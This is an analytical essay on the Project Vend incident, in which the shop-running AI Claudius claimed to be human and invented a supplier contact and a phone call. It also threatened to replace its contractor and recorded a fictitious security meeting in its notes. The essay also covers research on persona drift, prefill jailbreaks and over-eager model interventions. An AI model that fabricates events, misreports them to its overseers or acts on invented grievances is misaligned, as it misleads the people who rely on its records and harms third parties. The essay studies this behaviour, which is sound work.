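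Only one of these messages has been published. Anthropic released a screenshot of it, and the AI Weirdness post *when a chatbot runs your store* gives the wording. Claudius, writing from a Slack account named "andon-vending-bot", apologises to someone called Connor for being hard to find. It says it is at the vending location, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie", and will stay until 10:30 AM. The apology implies that Connor had told Claudius he couldn't find it, though he may have been playing along.

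Four months later, Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius had promised to be at the machine at 11:30, wearing a blue shirt. His account differs slightly from the screenshot, which is better evidence than his memory, though he may have been thinking of another customer's message.

Claudius's claim also changed during the day, from saying that it would come to saying that it was there. When people pointed out that it wasn't, it answered, according to the video, that it had been there and they had missed it. Unlike the message to Connor, this last claim could not be disproved by looking at the fridge.

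### The staff's objection

Anthropic employees told Claudius that a language model can't wear clothes or make a physical delivery. Claudius's system prompt had already described it as a digital agent that needed humans for physical work.

The two first-hand accounts of Claudius's reaction don't match. Petersson says that Claudius got defensive, insisted that it was a real person and became "kind of like adversarial". Anthropic writes that the confusion over its identity alarmed Claudius, which then "tried to send many emails" to the company's security team. Both could be true if Claudius first defended the claim and then became alarmed, but neither Petersson nor Anthropic describes what happened in between, and Petersson doesn't mention the emails.

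Other accounts also leave out the emails to security. TIME, which interviewed Anthropic staff, quotes the message to Connor but doesn't mention security. Anthropic's own video omits the emails, and Lewis-Kraus goes straight from the Simpsons' address to Claudius's return to normal. The evidence that Claudius tried to contact security therefore consists of half a sentence in Anthropic's write-up. Anthropic ran the experiment and had no obvious reason to invent the emails, so they very probably existed. But it says only that there were "many", without giving the number, the address Claudius used or what Claudius wrote. Nobody has published any of the emails or a statement from the security team about what it received.

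### What "tried to send" can mean

Claudius's email tool was contained, so messages it wrote there could reach a security inbox only if a person passed them on. This explains the word "tried", but it does not establish what happened on Claudius's side.

The tool most likely accepted the emails as if it were sending them. The office shop largely reused the code from the simulation, where the tool had accepted an email to the FBI without returning an error. If the office tool worked the same way, Claudius had no sign that its messages had failed. It would have seen only that nobody answered, which might be one reason it wrote so many.

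The tool could also have rejected the emails with an error message, in which case "many" would describe a series of failed attempts, perhaps to send the same email. Claudius may also not have had a valid address for Anthropic's security team. The published part of the system prompt has blanks for only two email addresses, Claudius's own and Andon Labs'. Claudius would have had to get the security team's address from somewhere else or make one up, as it had made up an account for customers' payments.

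A third reading is that an "email" to security might really have been a Slack message, since Claudius's instructions described its conversations with customers as email. A Slack message could have reached a real security employee. This reading seems the least likely of the three, because Anthropic knew which of Claudius's messages were emails and carefully distinguishes them elsewhere in its write-up.

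Popular retellings suggest more strongly that the messages reached security. Tom's Guide's *AI was given a 9-5 job for a month as an experiment* describes Claudius "spamming security with messages", but the record supports only many attempts, with no known deliveries. The same article says that Claudius went to Evergreen Terrace to sign a contract with a different restocker, whereas in Anthropic's account the imaginary contract was with Andon Labs. Someone at Andon Labs or Anthropic may have told the security team about the emails, but no published account says so.

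### How the date came up

Anthropic writes that Claudius eventually noticed the date, and that this seemed to give it "a pathway out". That sounds as though Claudius noticed the date on its own, but in the video the date "was pointed out to Claudius", and The Decoder writes that Claudius came up with its explanation only when someone mentioned 1 April.

According to Petersson, who gives the most detailed account, one person in the conversation became very uncomfortable and asked whether this was an April Fool's joke. People had started to suspect Andon Labs of staging the incident. Claudius then reasoned, in Petersson's paraphrase, that it might be "compromised for April 1" and that this was why it was behaving strangely.

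If he remembers this correctly, Claudius got both the date and the mistaken explanation from the customer, who put the explanation as a question. Anthropic says no part of the episode was a joke, and Petersson says Andon Labs did nothing to cause it.

Claudius stopped claiming to be human after a customer asked about a joke, though flat corrections about Sarah, the main office and its lack of a body had not stopped it. To accept any of those corrections, Claudius would have had to write that it had been wrong. With the joke as an explanation, it could drop the claim and blame somebody else for it. That may be why the question succeeded, but a single case can't show this, and the question also came last, after many hours of objections.

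### A meeting that never took place

Claudius next recorded a meeting with Anthropic security in its notes. According to the notes, security told Claudius that somebody had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. Petersson says the notes read like a transcript of a long meeting, supposedly attended by "the top security people at Anthropic". In this account, the meeting ended with the conclusion that Claudius had been compromised and should apologise to everyone it had offended.

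No such meeting happened. If the emails to security got no reply, as seems likely, the notes supplied one.

Claudius then told its customers about the joke and apologised. Anthropic describes the employees who received this explanation as "baffled". After that, Claudius stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop. Petersson was struck by how sudden the change was. He says the behaviour had been getting worse for "more than, like, 36 hours" and then stopped.

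Petersson's figure of 36 hours is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's dates. Anthropic places the conversation with Sarah on the afternoon of 31 March, and 36 hours from then would end at the close of 1 April at the earliest. Claudius may have recovered that late, or Petersson may have been rounding up or counting from earlier trouble, such as the complaints about late orders. Anthropic gives no time for the recovery.

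Anthropic says it doesn't know how Claudius recovered. Petersson, who cautioned that he is no expert on the matter, guessed that the text of the invented meeting may have cancelled out the effect of the earlier text. This is reasonable, because for a day and a half the text that the model was continuing had contained more and more messages written as if by a shopkeeper with a body. A note saying that the shopkeeper was software, that someone had tampered with it and that the matter was now settled makes it likely that the next message will be an apology, followed by ordinary business. Neither company reports having tested this, for instance by restarting Claudius from the same point without the note.

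Claudius also lost money when it was operating normally. Lewis-Kraus writes that on one day in April an accidental fire sale of tungsten cubes cut its net worth by 17 per cent. AI Weirdness reads the steepest fall in Anthropic's chart as a drop from about $900 to $750, which is also about 17 per cent.

### What the notes are worth

The story that ended the episode included the important truth that Claudius was not a person, but its account of how Claudius had come to think otherwise was false. Claudius had replaced one invented history with another, though the new one was compatible with its job of selling snacks.

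A manager who had been away for those two days and had only Claudius's notes to go by would have read that somebody at Anthropic had altered the shop's software as a prank, and that the security team knew about it and had explained everything to Claudius in a meeting. The sensible response would have been to find the prankster and ask who had access to the system. Nobody would have looked for the real fault, which was that the agent made up events and then acted on them, because in the notes Claudius was the victim. Its improved behaviour would have made the notes more believable, since an agent that has just apologised and gone back to work appears to have understood what went wrong.

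Presenting the story as meeting minutes also made it more believable. People tend to trust minutes because someone usually writes them during the meeting, and the participants can object. Claudius's meeting had no participants who could object, but its customers worked at the same company as the security team and could ask whether the meeting had taken place, just as an Andon Labs employee could say that there was no Sarah. An invented phone call with a distant supplier would have been much harder to check.

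Claudius also used these notes. If it looked up 1 April a week later, it would have found the meeting recorded there, with nothing to mark that entry as less reliable than a bank balance.

Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent would make up a story and then look for ways to get out of it. He compared its claim to be human with its story about the friend from the snack conference. In both cases, it got out of the difficulty without admitting that it had made anything up.

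A better source is a log kept by the surrounding program, because the model can add to it only by doing something. Backlund and Petersson published extracts from a log of this kind for their simulated shop. The extracts number each message and show each use of a tool, so a reader can see that the model did write to the FBI and what it had misunderstood beforehand. A similar log from the office would contain the emails to security and no meeting with them. It would also settle most of the open questions about the emails, and Andon Labs or Anthropic presumably still has one.

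The problem has persisted since Claude Sonnet 3.7. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, while attacking real systems, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

### The threat and the appeal to security

The threat to Andon Labs and the emails to security have little in common except that they came less than a day apart and, in Anthropic's account, each followed a correction by a human.

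Claudius used the one form of pressure a client has over a contractor when it threatened to drop Andon Labs. It had a grievance about someone else's conduct and proposed to resolve it by replacing the people who had contradicted it. If it had been able to do so, Andon Labs would have lost the work, and Claudius would no longer have had the people best placed to notice its mistakes.

A security team is an authority that people turn to when something is wrong, not a business partner, and Claudius had nothing to offer it or take away from it. On Anthropic's reading, the problem this time was Claudius itself. That also distinguishes the emails from the simulated report to the FBI, in which the model accused others of a crime. An agent that finds its own behaviour alarming and tells its company's security staff is doing roughly what its developers would want, and what a human employee in the same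 position should do.

This favourable interpretation depends on emails that nobody outside the two companies has read. Anthropic's phrase "alarmed by the identity confusion" would equally fit an agent that still believed it was human and was alarmed because its customers kept calling it software. In that case the emails might have been complaints about the customers, much more like the FBI report. Claudius's notes on the invented meeting are the best clue to what the emails contained. In the notes, security explains why Claudius had believed it was a person, which suggests that Claudius had wanted to know this. But Claudius wrote them after someone had mentioned April Fool's Day, so they may show only what it wanted to know by then.

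Claudius could more easily have found out what it was by asking the staff of Andon Labs, who answered questions for free according to its system prompt. But by the morning of 1 April, it was trying to get rid of the company. If the email tool handled the messages to security the same way as Claudius's orders to wholesalers, Andon Labs received them.

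## What real people and real channels changed in spring 2025

The program that ran the office fridge was mostly the same one that had run the simulated shop. Backlund told Latent Space that he and Petersson replaced only the simulated parts, such as the sales, which let them finish the first version in about three days. A test and a real trial are rarely this similar, so differences in what the agents did deserve careful study.

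Most of the simulated parts that real people replaced were ones that could answer the agent. Andon Labs staff took over the wholesalers' replies from GPT-4o and carried the snacks in place of the sub-agent. Anthropic employees replaced the sales formula. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* describes the simulated customers as AI bots, which makes them sound more talkative than they were. Their purchases reached the agent as numbers in a morning report, and they could not ask for tungsten or complain that an order was late.

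In the simulation, new email waits until the next morning, but in the office, people wrote whenever they liked. Backlund gives the example of ten parallel Slack conversations in which new messages arrive at random, so a single agent has to keep switching between orders. This was such a bad experience for customers that Andon Labs later ran several branches of the agent in parallel, but in March 2025 one agent was still handling everyone.

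Some differences between the office shop and the simulation did not involve people. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was not among the nine models in the Vending-Bench paper, and had somewhat different tools. There was also only one office shop, whereas Backlund and Petersson could run the same simulated set-up five times and then change one thing. For example, when they cut GPT-4o mini's daily fee to zero, it sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. Neither company has published a comparable experiment on Claudius.

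### Who was at the other end

A false accusation can be harmless or serious depending on who receives it. The table compares the simulated shop, the office shop's email and a hypothetical shop whose email reaches anyone the agent writes to.

| | Full simulation | Real people behind a contained channel (Project Vend) | Live channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the message | GPT-4o, if the address belongs to a real wholesaler; otherwise only researchers reading the log | Andon Labs staff | The person the agent wrote to, and anyone they forward it to |
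| Who can answer | GPT-4o, in the wholesaler's role | Andon Labs, as itself or as a wholesaler | The recipient, or a manager or lawyer acting for them |
| Who can be harmed | Nobody outside the experiment | Mainly the staff who have to deal with it | Anyone the message names or reaches |
| Who can stop it | No one needs to | Andon Labs, by not passing it on | Nobody before delivery |
| How it can be undone | Start a new run | Explain it to the few people who saw it | Retract it and apologise, if the owners find out |

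The email tool puts Project Vend in the middle column. Landymore writes in *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* that the agent could "even contact outside distributors". Claudius had reason to believe this, but its orders went to Andon Labs.

Slack was an exception because it was much closer to a live channel for the Anthropic employees who used it. Andon Labs later had a human review an agent's outgoing email, which is somewhere between the contained and live versions.

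### The complaint and the threat to leave

In the full simulation, the restocker is a sub-agent and has no job to lose. The main agent can look up the sub-agent's tools, give it instructions and ask it what it did. A complaint to the sub-agent's employer would go to an invented address, and nobody would reply. The main agent could stop giving the sub-agent work, but the machine would then stay empty and the daily fee would use up the balance, until the researchers started another run.

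In the office, Claudius sent its complaint to the company that had built it. Backlund knew that Claudius had invented the phone call, so the employee was very unlikely to get into trouble. Andon Labs staff lost some time arguing with their own software and may have found it unpleasant, but they could disregard its threat to leave.

Claudius never had a live channel, so we can only infer what would have happened through one. If the restocker had been an ordinary local firm with a dozen clients, its manager would have received a formal complaint from a paying client about an employee's behaviour and tone that mentioned an earlier phone call. The manager wouldn't have had Claudius's log, and might not have known that the client was software. The employee would presumably have disputed the complaint. But the manager would have had a business reason to keep the client happy, and might have moved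 the employee to another site without working out what had happened.

Claudius's complaint would have been more dangerous than Claude 3.5 Haiku's one-second ultimatum because its wording was mild. Most real suppliers would have deleted the ultimatum or passed it around the office. Claudius's complaint sounds like one from an ordinary dissatisfied client, and the late orders behind it were probably real.

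The threat to find another restocker could also have done damage, especially in the form Backlund remembers, in which Claudius ended the partnership. A real firm that received this message might have given its staff other work the same day. It might also have needed a lawyer to find out whether the message legally ended the contract, which would have depended on the authority the shop's owners had given Claudius. Meanwhile, Claudius could have asked a competitor for a quote. Claudius was selling snacks as usual a day or so later, so the owners might have learned of the dispute only when nobody came to fill the fridge.

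Even in this version, people could have repaired most of the damage. An owner who noticed quickly could have called the firm, explained that the shop's AI had malfunctioned and asked the firm to come back. The employee's position would have been harder to repair, because the owner might not have known about the complaint.

### The emails to security

The simulated report to the FBI is a reasonable proxy for a security alert in a full simulation. No investigator spent time on it because none saw it. Only the researchers had to read it, and they were looking for this kind of behaviour.

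If Claudius's emails to security went to Andon Labs, staff there spent a little time reading them, and Anthropic's security team didn't have to deal with them. The Andon Labs staff would already have known that Claudius was confused.

The live version is again inference. The security team would have received many emails from an AI system in its own building. The system had web access and a Slack account, and it was apparently reporting that something was wrong with it. A security team can't safely ignore that, because someone might have tampered with the system. The team would probably have asked Andon Labs for the logs, checked who had access and perhaps suspended the Slack account. Then Claudius would have started telling people about a meeting with the team. The team would have known there was no such meeting, but might still have had to check whether somebody had impersonated them.

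An investigation like this could easily take several people most of a day. After a few such false alarms, a team might also start filtering out the sender's messages and miss a real report.

A contained channel has the opposite problem of holding back true alarms along with false ones. If somebody had altered Claudius on 1 April, its emails about it would have reached the security team only if Andon Labs had passed them on. That arrangement was reasonable for a month-long experiment because the people receiving the emails understood the system. It would be a bad arrangement in an ordinary business where nobody reads the agent's outgoing mail.

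### Did people make Claudius behave worse?

When a Latent Space host asked how humans differed from the simulation, Backlund answered, "Humans are just out of distribution." The phrase usually describes inputs unlike those in a model's training data. Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing and mostly answers people's questions, so Backlund may have been joking, or he may have meant that people did things the simulation had left out. The host added that these were people at Anthropic who were trying to test Claude, and Petersson agreed that they were a "very narrow" sample of humanity.

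Petersson told PYMNTS that the biggest reason the agent did worse in the office than in simulation was that customers could interact with it, which "created all of these strange scenarios".

There is good evidence that real customers affected the shop's finances. According to Anthropic, they talked Claudius into discount codes and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. The simulated customers had no way to ask for such things. But real customers also gave Claudius good opportunities and advice. One offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Another employee suggested taking pre-orders for special items, which Claudius turned into a "Custom Concierge" service. It is unfair to blame people in general for the shop's losses, because some tried to help it make money.

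The evidence that people caused the threats is much weaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported its daily fee to the FBI, though no human wrote to it during the run. Haiku threatened its supplier while corresponding only with GPT-4o. Claude models could therefore escalate in this way before anyone at Anthropic had teased Claudius.

In Anthropic's account, Claudius invented Sarah before an employee corrected it, so the correction can't have caused the invention. It may have caused the threat that followed, though. Without the correction, the conversation with Sarah might have remained one more false statement that nobody acted on.

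Yet when customers corrected Claudius on other occasions, it didn't reliably act on what they said, but it didn't become hostile or make threats either. One pointed out that it was charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and Claudius kept selling it. Another questioned a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees, given that nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic. Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!", and eventually announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

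In the project's second phase, an employee corrected the agents about the law, and this time they backed down. Anthropic reports that an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive that Anthropic had put above it, were ready to agree until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan and apologised for the "initial overreach".

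On another occasion, an employee told Claudius that people were taking items without paying. Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius dropped the offer and added that the chief executive would have had to approve it anyway.

These corrections were about prices, plans and rules, while those of 31 March were about things Claudius had presented as its own experience, such as a conversation and a phone call. This may be why it reacted so differently. An agent can change a price without contradicting anything it has said about its past, but agreeing that Sarah doesn't exist means admitting that it made her up. This explanation fits the published cases, but there are only a few. The second phase also used newer models, Claude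 Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better instructions and tools, which may explain the improvement.

Tone may have mattered too. Anthropic describes the correction about the minimum wage as gentle, whereas Backlund's short messages had offended Claudius. But Backlund also tried to "conciliate" Claudius, as Landymore puts it, without success.

### What people did for the recovery

The recovery also followed a conversation with the person who asked whether the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Anyone who blames the staff for the threat because it followed a correction should also give them some credit for the recovery.

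Still, an agent can recover without human help. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in the simulation when it reread an old email and noticed the date. Backlund and Petersson say some other runs also derailed and later resumed sales, though they describe recovery as rare. Gemini's old email and the question about April Fool's Day each gave an agent information it could use from outside its own story.

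In the second phase, Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes went all night without such information, with no human teasing or correcting them. Anthropic staff would wake up to find that the two agents had been writing to each other about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of this as its "ultimate final achievement". Petersson guessed on Latent Space that the agents' own messages had filled their context windows and crowded out everything else. He thinks the conversation then drifted towards the models' underlying character, as helpful assistants who agree with each other. More forceful prompts eventually stopped the behaviour.

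So people probably changed the course of the episode, by giving Claudius something to argue with on 31 March and a way to back down on 1 April. Their most useful contribution was probably to keep telling it true things, even though it rejected most of them.

One episode can't establish even this much with confidence. The model, the customers, the tools and the pace of messages all changed between the simulation and the office, so no one can attribute the difference in behaviour to the people alone. The episode also doesn't show how often a correction would lead to a threat. A better test would restart Claudius many times from the afternoon of 31 March, with an employee correcting it about Sarah in some runs, nobody replying in others, and someone playing along in the rest. Neither company reports having tried this.

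### Were the stakes too low to matter?

There is a reasonable case for treating the whole episode as a funny story. Claudius's customers worked for the company that made it, and many of them enjoyed trying to trip it up. Its emails were contained. The shop's modest losses had little to do with Sarah or the blazer. No published account describes anyone losing work or money because of the threat or the security emails. Anthropic notes that Claudius's suspicion of Andon Labs was fleeting and arose in "a controlled, experimental environment".

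Anthropic asks people to consider the "externalities of autonomy", borrowing the economists' word for harm to people who had no say in a decision. It mentions distress to an agent's customers and coworkers, unfounded suspicion of legitimate businesses, and "cascading effects" when agents manage a larger share of the economy. It doesn't argue that the episode did serious harm, and it declines to predict an economy full of AI agents having identity crises.

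Petersson remembers one person in the office becoming very uncomfortable, which gives some support to the point about distress. The staff knew they were dealing with an experimental AI, but a customer who didn't know might have believed its claim to be human, or worried that a real shopkeeper was having a breakdown. This harm doesn't depend on email either, since the staff received the strange messages on Slack.

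The risk to other businesses is more speculative, because an agent would need a real channel to reach them. But the stakes were low in March 2025 because of how Andon Labs had set up the experiment, and the company soon gave its agents more freedom. By June 2026, Petersson was telling Fortune that he didn't think humans could run the office shop much better, and the company's agents were managing supply chains elsewhere.

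Cascading effects are the hardest of the three to judge. Anthropic worries most about many agents that run on similar models and "tend to go wrong for similar reasons". In the simulated shops, models from several developers made the same mistake about delivery dates, which gives this worry some support. The second phase adds a more direct example. Anthropic introduced Seymour Cash partly to stop Claudius from giving money away, and discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But Cash approved Claudius's requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

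That is good evidence that one AI may fail to catch another's mistakes when both run on the same model. It doesn't show a cascade, in which one agent's error sets off errors in other businesses. A false complaint from Claudius might start one if the restocking firm also used an AI, and that AI accepted the complaint and cancelled the employee's shifts. But in March 2025 Claudius was the only agent in the shop, and the people at Andon Labs who received its complaint knew not to believe it.

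## June 2025 onwards: explanations of the episode

Anthropic published its account on 27 June 2025, almost three months after the episode. Anthropic still could not say what had triggered the confusion or how Claudius had recovered, but wrote that the case showed how unpredictable models are "in long-context settings". When Anthropic reported on the second phase that December, it mentioned a "strange identity crisis" but again did not explain it.

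A full explanation would have to account for the invented events, the claim to be human, the threat to Andon Labs, the emails to security and the sudden recovery. It would also have to account for why the episode began on the nineteenth day of a shop that ran for about five weeks. No single candidate explanation covers all of this, but several could be true together.

### Deception, a name and a date

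Claudius discovered that its supposed emails with customers were Slack messages. Anthropic mentions this just before repeating that it doesn't know what caused the episode. Anthropic doesn't say when Claudius found out, or argue that the discovery was the cause.

The mix-up probably contributed to the quarrel over Backlund's short replies. But learning that it has been misled about its email gives an agent a reason to distrust its contractor, not a reason to believe it owns a blazer. The agents in the simulated shop were deceived far more thoroughly, since every wholesaler that answered them was another AI, yet in the published extracts none of these agents claims to have a body.

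The owner's role in the system prompt is a better candidate explanation for Claudius's claim to be human. Most of the business letters a model learns from were written by people who could visit the shop in person, so a model writing as an owner has many examples of physically present owners to imitate. On The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson said he and Backlund had wanted a name close to "Claude" that sounded like a human or a pet. Because the model was Claude Sonnet, the shopkeeper's full name became Claudius Sonnet. Backlund said that an agent with a long memory "feels like sort of its own person".

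Hints of this appear in the simulation too. In one poor run that Backlund and Petersson describe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied for a US employer's tax number and arranged meetings with vendors about other locations, though it had no way to attend them.

However, the same prompt also told Claudius that it was a digital agent, as Anthropic points out in a footnote preserved in *FOG* (2025), a blog post that reprints the whole write-up. That line could have had less effect over time. Researchers have found that models follow a character described in their system prompt less closely after a few turns, because their attention to the prompt declines. This would also weaken the line about being an owner, but Claudius repeated that part every time it wrote as an owner.

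A software fault could also have removed the line. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), a paper on long-running agents, cites bug reports that Anthropic's coding agent failed to restore custom instructions when resuming a session. Nothing published suggests that this happened to Claudius.

Neither the deception nor the prompt explains why the episode began when it did, because, as far as anyone has said, both were in place from the start.

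The date did change, and *FOG* proposes that Claudius started an April Fool's prank and got caught up in it. This is unlikely, because Claudius invented Sarah on the afternoon of 31 March, and Petersson remembers a person bringing up the date the next day. The post also describes a discussion of the episode with Claude Opus 4, a later model, which at first dismissed the story as Anthropic's own April Fool's joke. Claude models seem quick to offer that explanation, which may be part of why Claudius accepted it.

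### Old notes and full windows

False notes are another possible explanation, since Claudius could later read them as fact. Anthropic says learning and memory were "substantial challenges" in the first phase.

The only false note anyone has described, however, is the one about the meeting with security, which came at the end of the episode. No one has reported that Sarah or the contract signing was in the notes beforehand. Claudius also may not have reread its notes much, and a false note could mislead it only if it read the note. In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and, according to Backlund and Petersson, never retrieved any of it.

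Backlund's later remark that full context windows crashed the simulated agents conflicts with his own paper and is hard to reconcile with what Petersson had told Latent Space about a minute earlier. Petersson said the simulated agent had a sliding window, so the amount of text stayed constant when the breakdowns happened. The models could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens, so a 30,000-token window was full only by the limit Andon Labs had set. Agents with 10,000-token windows also got worse over time.

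If Claudius had a window of that size, its conversations with the staff probably filled it long before 31 March. The window would then have stayed full for the rest of the month, including the weeks when Claudius claimed to be only a shopkeeping program. So the amount of text probably mattered less than its contents, which by the night of 31 March included a long argument.

### Corrections that led to new inventions

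A model continues the text it is given. When someone objected to one of Claudius's stories, that text included both the objection and Claudius's earlier statement, and one natural way to continue it was to insist on the story again, with more detail.

Anthropic's tests support this. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trick in which a user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model goes on to give harmful advice. Anthropic attributes this to the model trying to stay consistent with those words. In a related test, the model receives a long, made-up conversation in which it has already behaved badly. Opus 4 went along with the next harmful request about 25 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that ran the shop. Claudius, however, wrote its misleading history itself rather than receiving it from an attacker.

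This is the best explanation of how the story grew from a phone call to a visit in person. But it can't explain why Claudius invented Sarah, because no one had contradicted Claudius by then. And a rate of 25 per cent means the models usually broke with the false history, so a correction doesn't make further invention inevitable.

### The assistant axis

None of this explains why Claudius went from making things up to claiming to be human. Later research on how models keep or lose their trained character is more helpful. In 2025, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identified patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for the pattern that corresponds to being an AI assistant.

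Lu and colleagues used three models whose inner workings anyone can examine: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a lawyer, a ghost and a hive, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per character. For each token it writes, a model computes a long list of numbers called activations. They averaged these over the answers in which the model really played the part, and separately over answers it gave as its ordinary self.

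The assistant axis is the difference between the two:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{characters}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average for the model's usual assistant self, and $\bar{h}_{\text{characters}}$ is the average over all the fully played characters. The further an answer's activations lie in the direction $v$, the more the model is behaving as its usual assistant. This direction closely matched the main way the characters differed, with consultants and reviewers near the assistant's end and bards and ghosts at the other. The characters fell in almost the same order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

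Lu and colleagues then pushed the models along the axis by adding a multiple of $v$ to their activations, a technique called steering. They assigned the models 50 ordinary jobs and asked them who they were. Without steering, the models typically accepted the job but still said they were AIs. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant and told it that it was a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. As an economist, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Claudius's claim to have signed a contract at its contractor's headquarters is very similar.

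These models usually did not claim a human life when given only a job, but they often did when the job was combined with a shift away from the assistant. That could explain how Claudius sold snacks under the same prompt for weeks before it claimed to be a person. Qwen invented human lives most often, Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama was evenly split between the two. The study did not include Claude, so it doesn't show which way Claude would go.

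### What could have moved Claudius along the axis

Models can also drift from the assistant persona without steering. Lu and colleagues had other AIs play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI.

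The user's latest message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Practical requests with a clear end kept the models in character, while emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own workings drove them out of it.

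On this evidence, some of the attempts to correct Claudius may have made things worse. When Backlund wrote that Claudius had hallucinated the phone call, he was commenting on the model's workings, and Claudius's claim to have visited Evergreen Terrace followed. Staff made the same kind of comment the next morning when they told Claudius that it was a language model without a body.

Other parts of the record fit this explanation less well. An order for a tungsten cube is a practical request with a clear end, so it should have returned Claudius to the assistant's range. A run of ordinary how-to questions did this in one of the study's examples, in which Qwen was playing a dealer in inside information. Yet Claudius told customers who asked about their orders that it was human. This may be because a single agent was handling all the conversations, so the model may have read each order alongside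 the argument. The conversation in which Claudius mentioned Sarah was also practical, since it was about restocking.

The study also has limits that matter here. Lu and colleagues point out that none of their models was among the most capable or reasoned step by step before answering. Their longest conversations were far shorter than Claudius's month of work.

Drift can also go the other way. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes agents that start a long session with a distinctive character and slide towards correct but generic answers. Something similar happened to Claudius in its ordinary work, where it acted as an obliging assistant rather than the entrepreneur the founders had wanted. On 31 March it became a more particular character, claiming a past and, soon after, clothes. *ContextEcho* (2026) is a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, but running a shop and arguing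 with its staff is rather different work.

The assistant axis makes Claudius's claim to be human much less mysterious, but it does not explain what moved Claudius along the axis that afternoon.

### Too eager to act

Anthropic's comparison with over-eager models may help to explain why Claudius threatened to drop its contractor, since confusion doesn't necessarily lead an agent to make threats. The footnote that *FOG* preserves cites page 44 of the May 2025 system card.

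The section that begins there is mostly about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic put the model in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line, and told it something like "take initiative" or "act boldly". Opus 4 often locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to the media and the police. In one example, it was managing information for a simulated drug company and found plans to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. Before the simulated user could step in, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, and copied the news organisation ProPublica.

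Anthropic also had a classifier search 414 test transcripts for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 cases for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The scenarios were designed to provoke trouble, so the totals are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they show that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that ran the shop, had this tendency before Opus 4 drew wide attention to it.

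Unlike the prompt in the drug company scenario, the published part of Claudius's prompt contains no instruction to act boldly. The drug company's fraud was also real within its scenario, whereas Claudius had made up much of its case. Anthropic had warned in the system card that this kind of intervention could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information, which in this case came from Claudius itself.

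Over-eagerness therefore explains part of what Claudius did with its false beliefs, especially the complaint to Andon Labs' management. It may also explain the emails to security, depending on their content, but it doesn't explain where the beliefs came from. Most likely, the role of owner gave Claudius a human character to play, the argument gave that character something to defend, and a tendency to act on little evidence turned the argument into a threat. The first invention remains unexplained, except that this model sometimes made things up.

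### "Irked" and "alarmed"

Anthropic's account describes Claudius in emotional terms, as "irked" with Andon Labs and later "alarmed" by the confusion over its identity. Critics of such language think it misleads readers about what these systems are. Lewis-Kraus quotes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who call language models "mathy maths" and "stochastic parrots".

The most detailed objection to this wording is in a discourse analysis of Anthropic's write-up. Google's Gemini 3 Flash generated the analysis in December 2025. According to the analysis, alarm requires subjective experience, which Claudius lacked, and Claudius produced alarmed text because such text was a likely continuation. A further objection in the analysis is that talk of an identity crisis draws attention away from the people who let an unreliable model write to staff unsupervised.

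The point about responsibility is fair, because Andon Labs and Anthropic chose the prompt, the tools and the level of supervision, and "identity crisis" can make a design problem sound like a personal misfortune. But the evidence does not establish that there was no alarm, nor does it establish that Claudius suffered. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist whom Lewis-Kraus also quotes, says that it is acceptable "to not know".

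Until more is known, "irked" and "alarmed" are best read as descriptions of Claudius's messages. Readers can partly check "irked" against the published phrases, which are stiff and formal, but they can't check "alarmed" because nobody has released the emails to security.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) also makes a practical case for reasoning about AI assistants in human terms. It argues that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Talking to an AI assistant is then roughly like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing. A shorter Anthropic post, *The persona selection model*, gives the blazer and tie as an example of Claude describing itself as human, but presents no new evidence about the episode.

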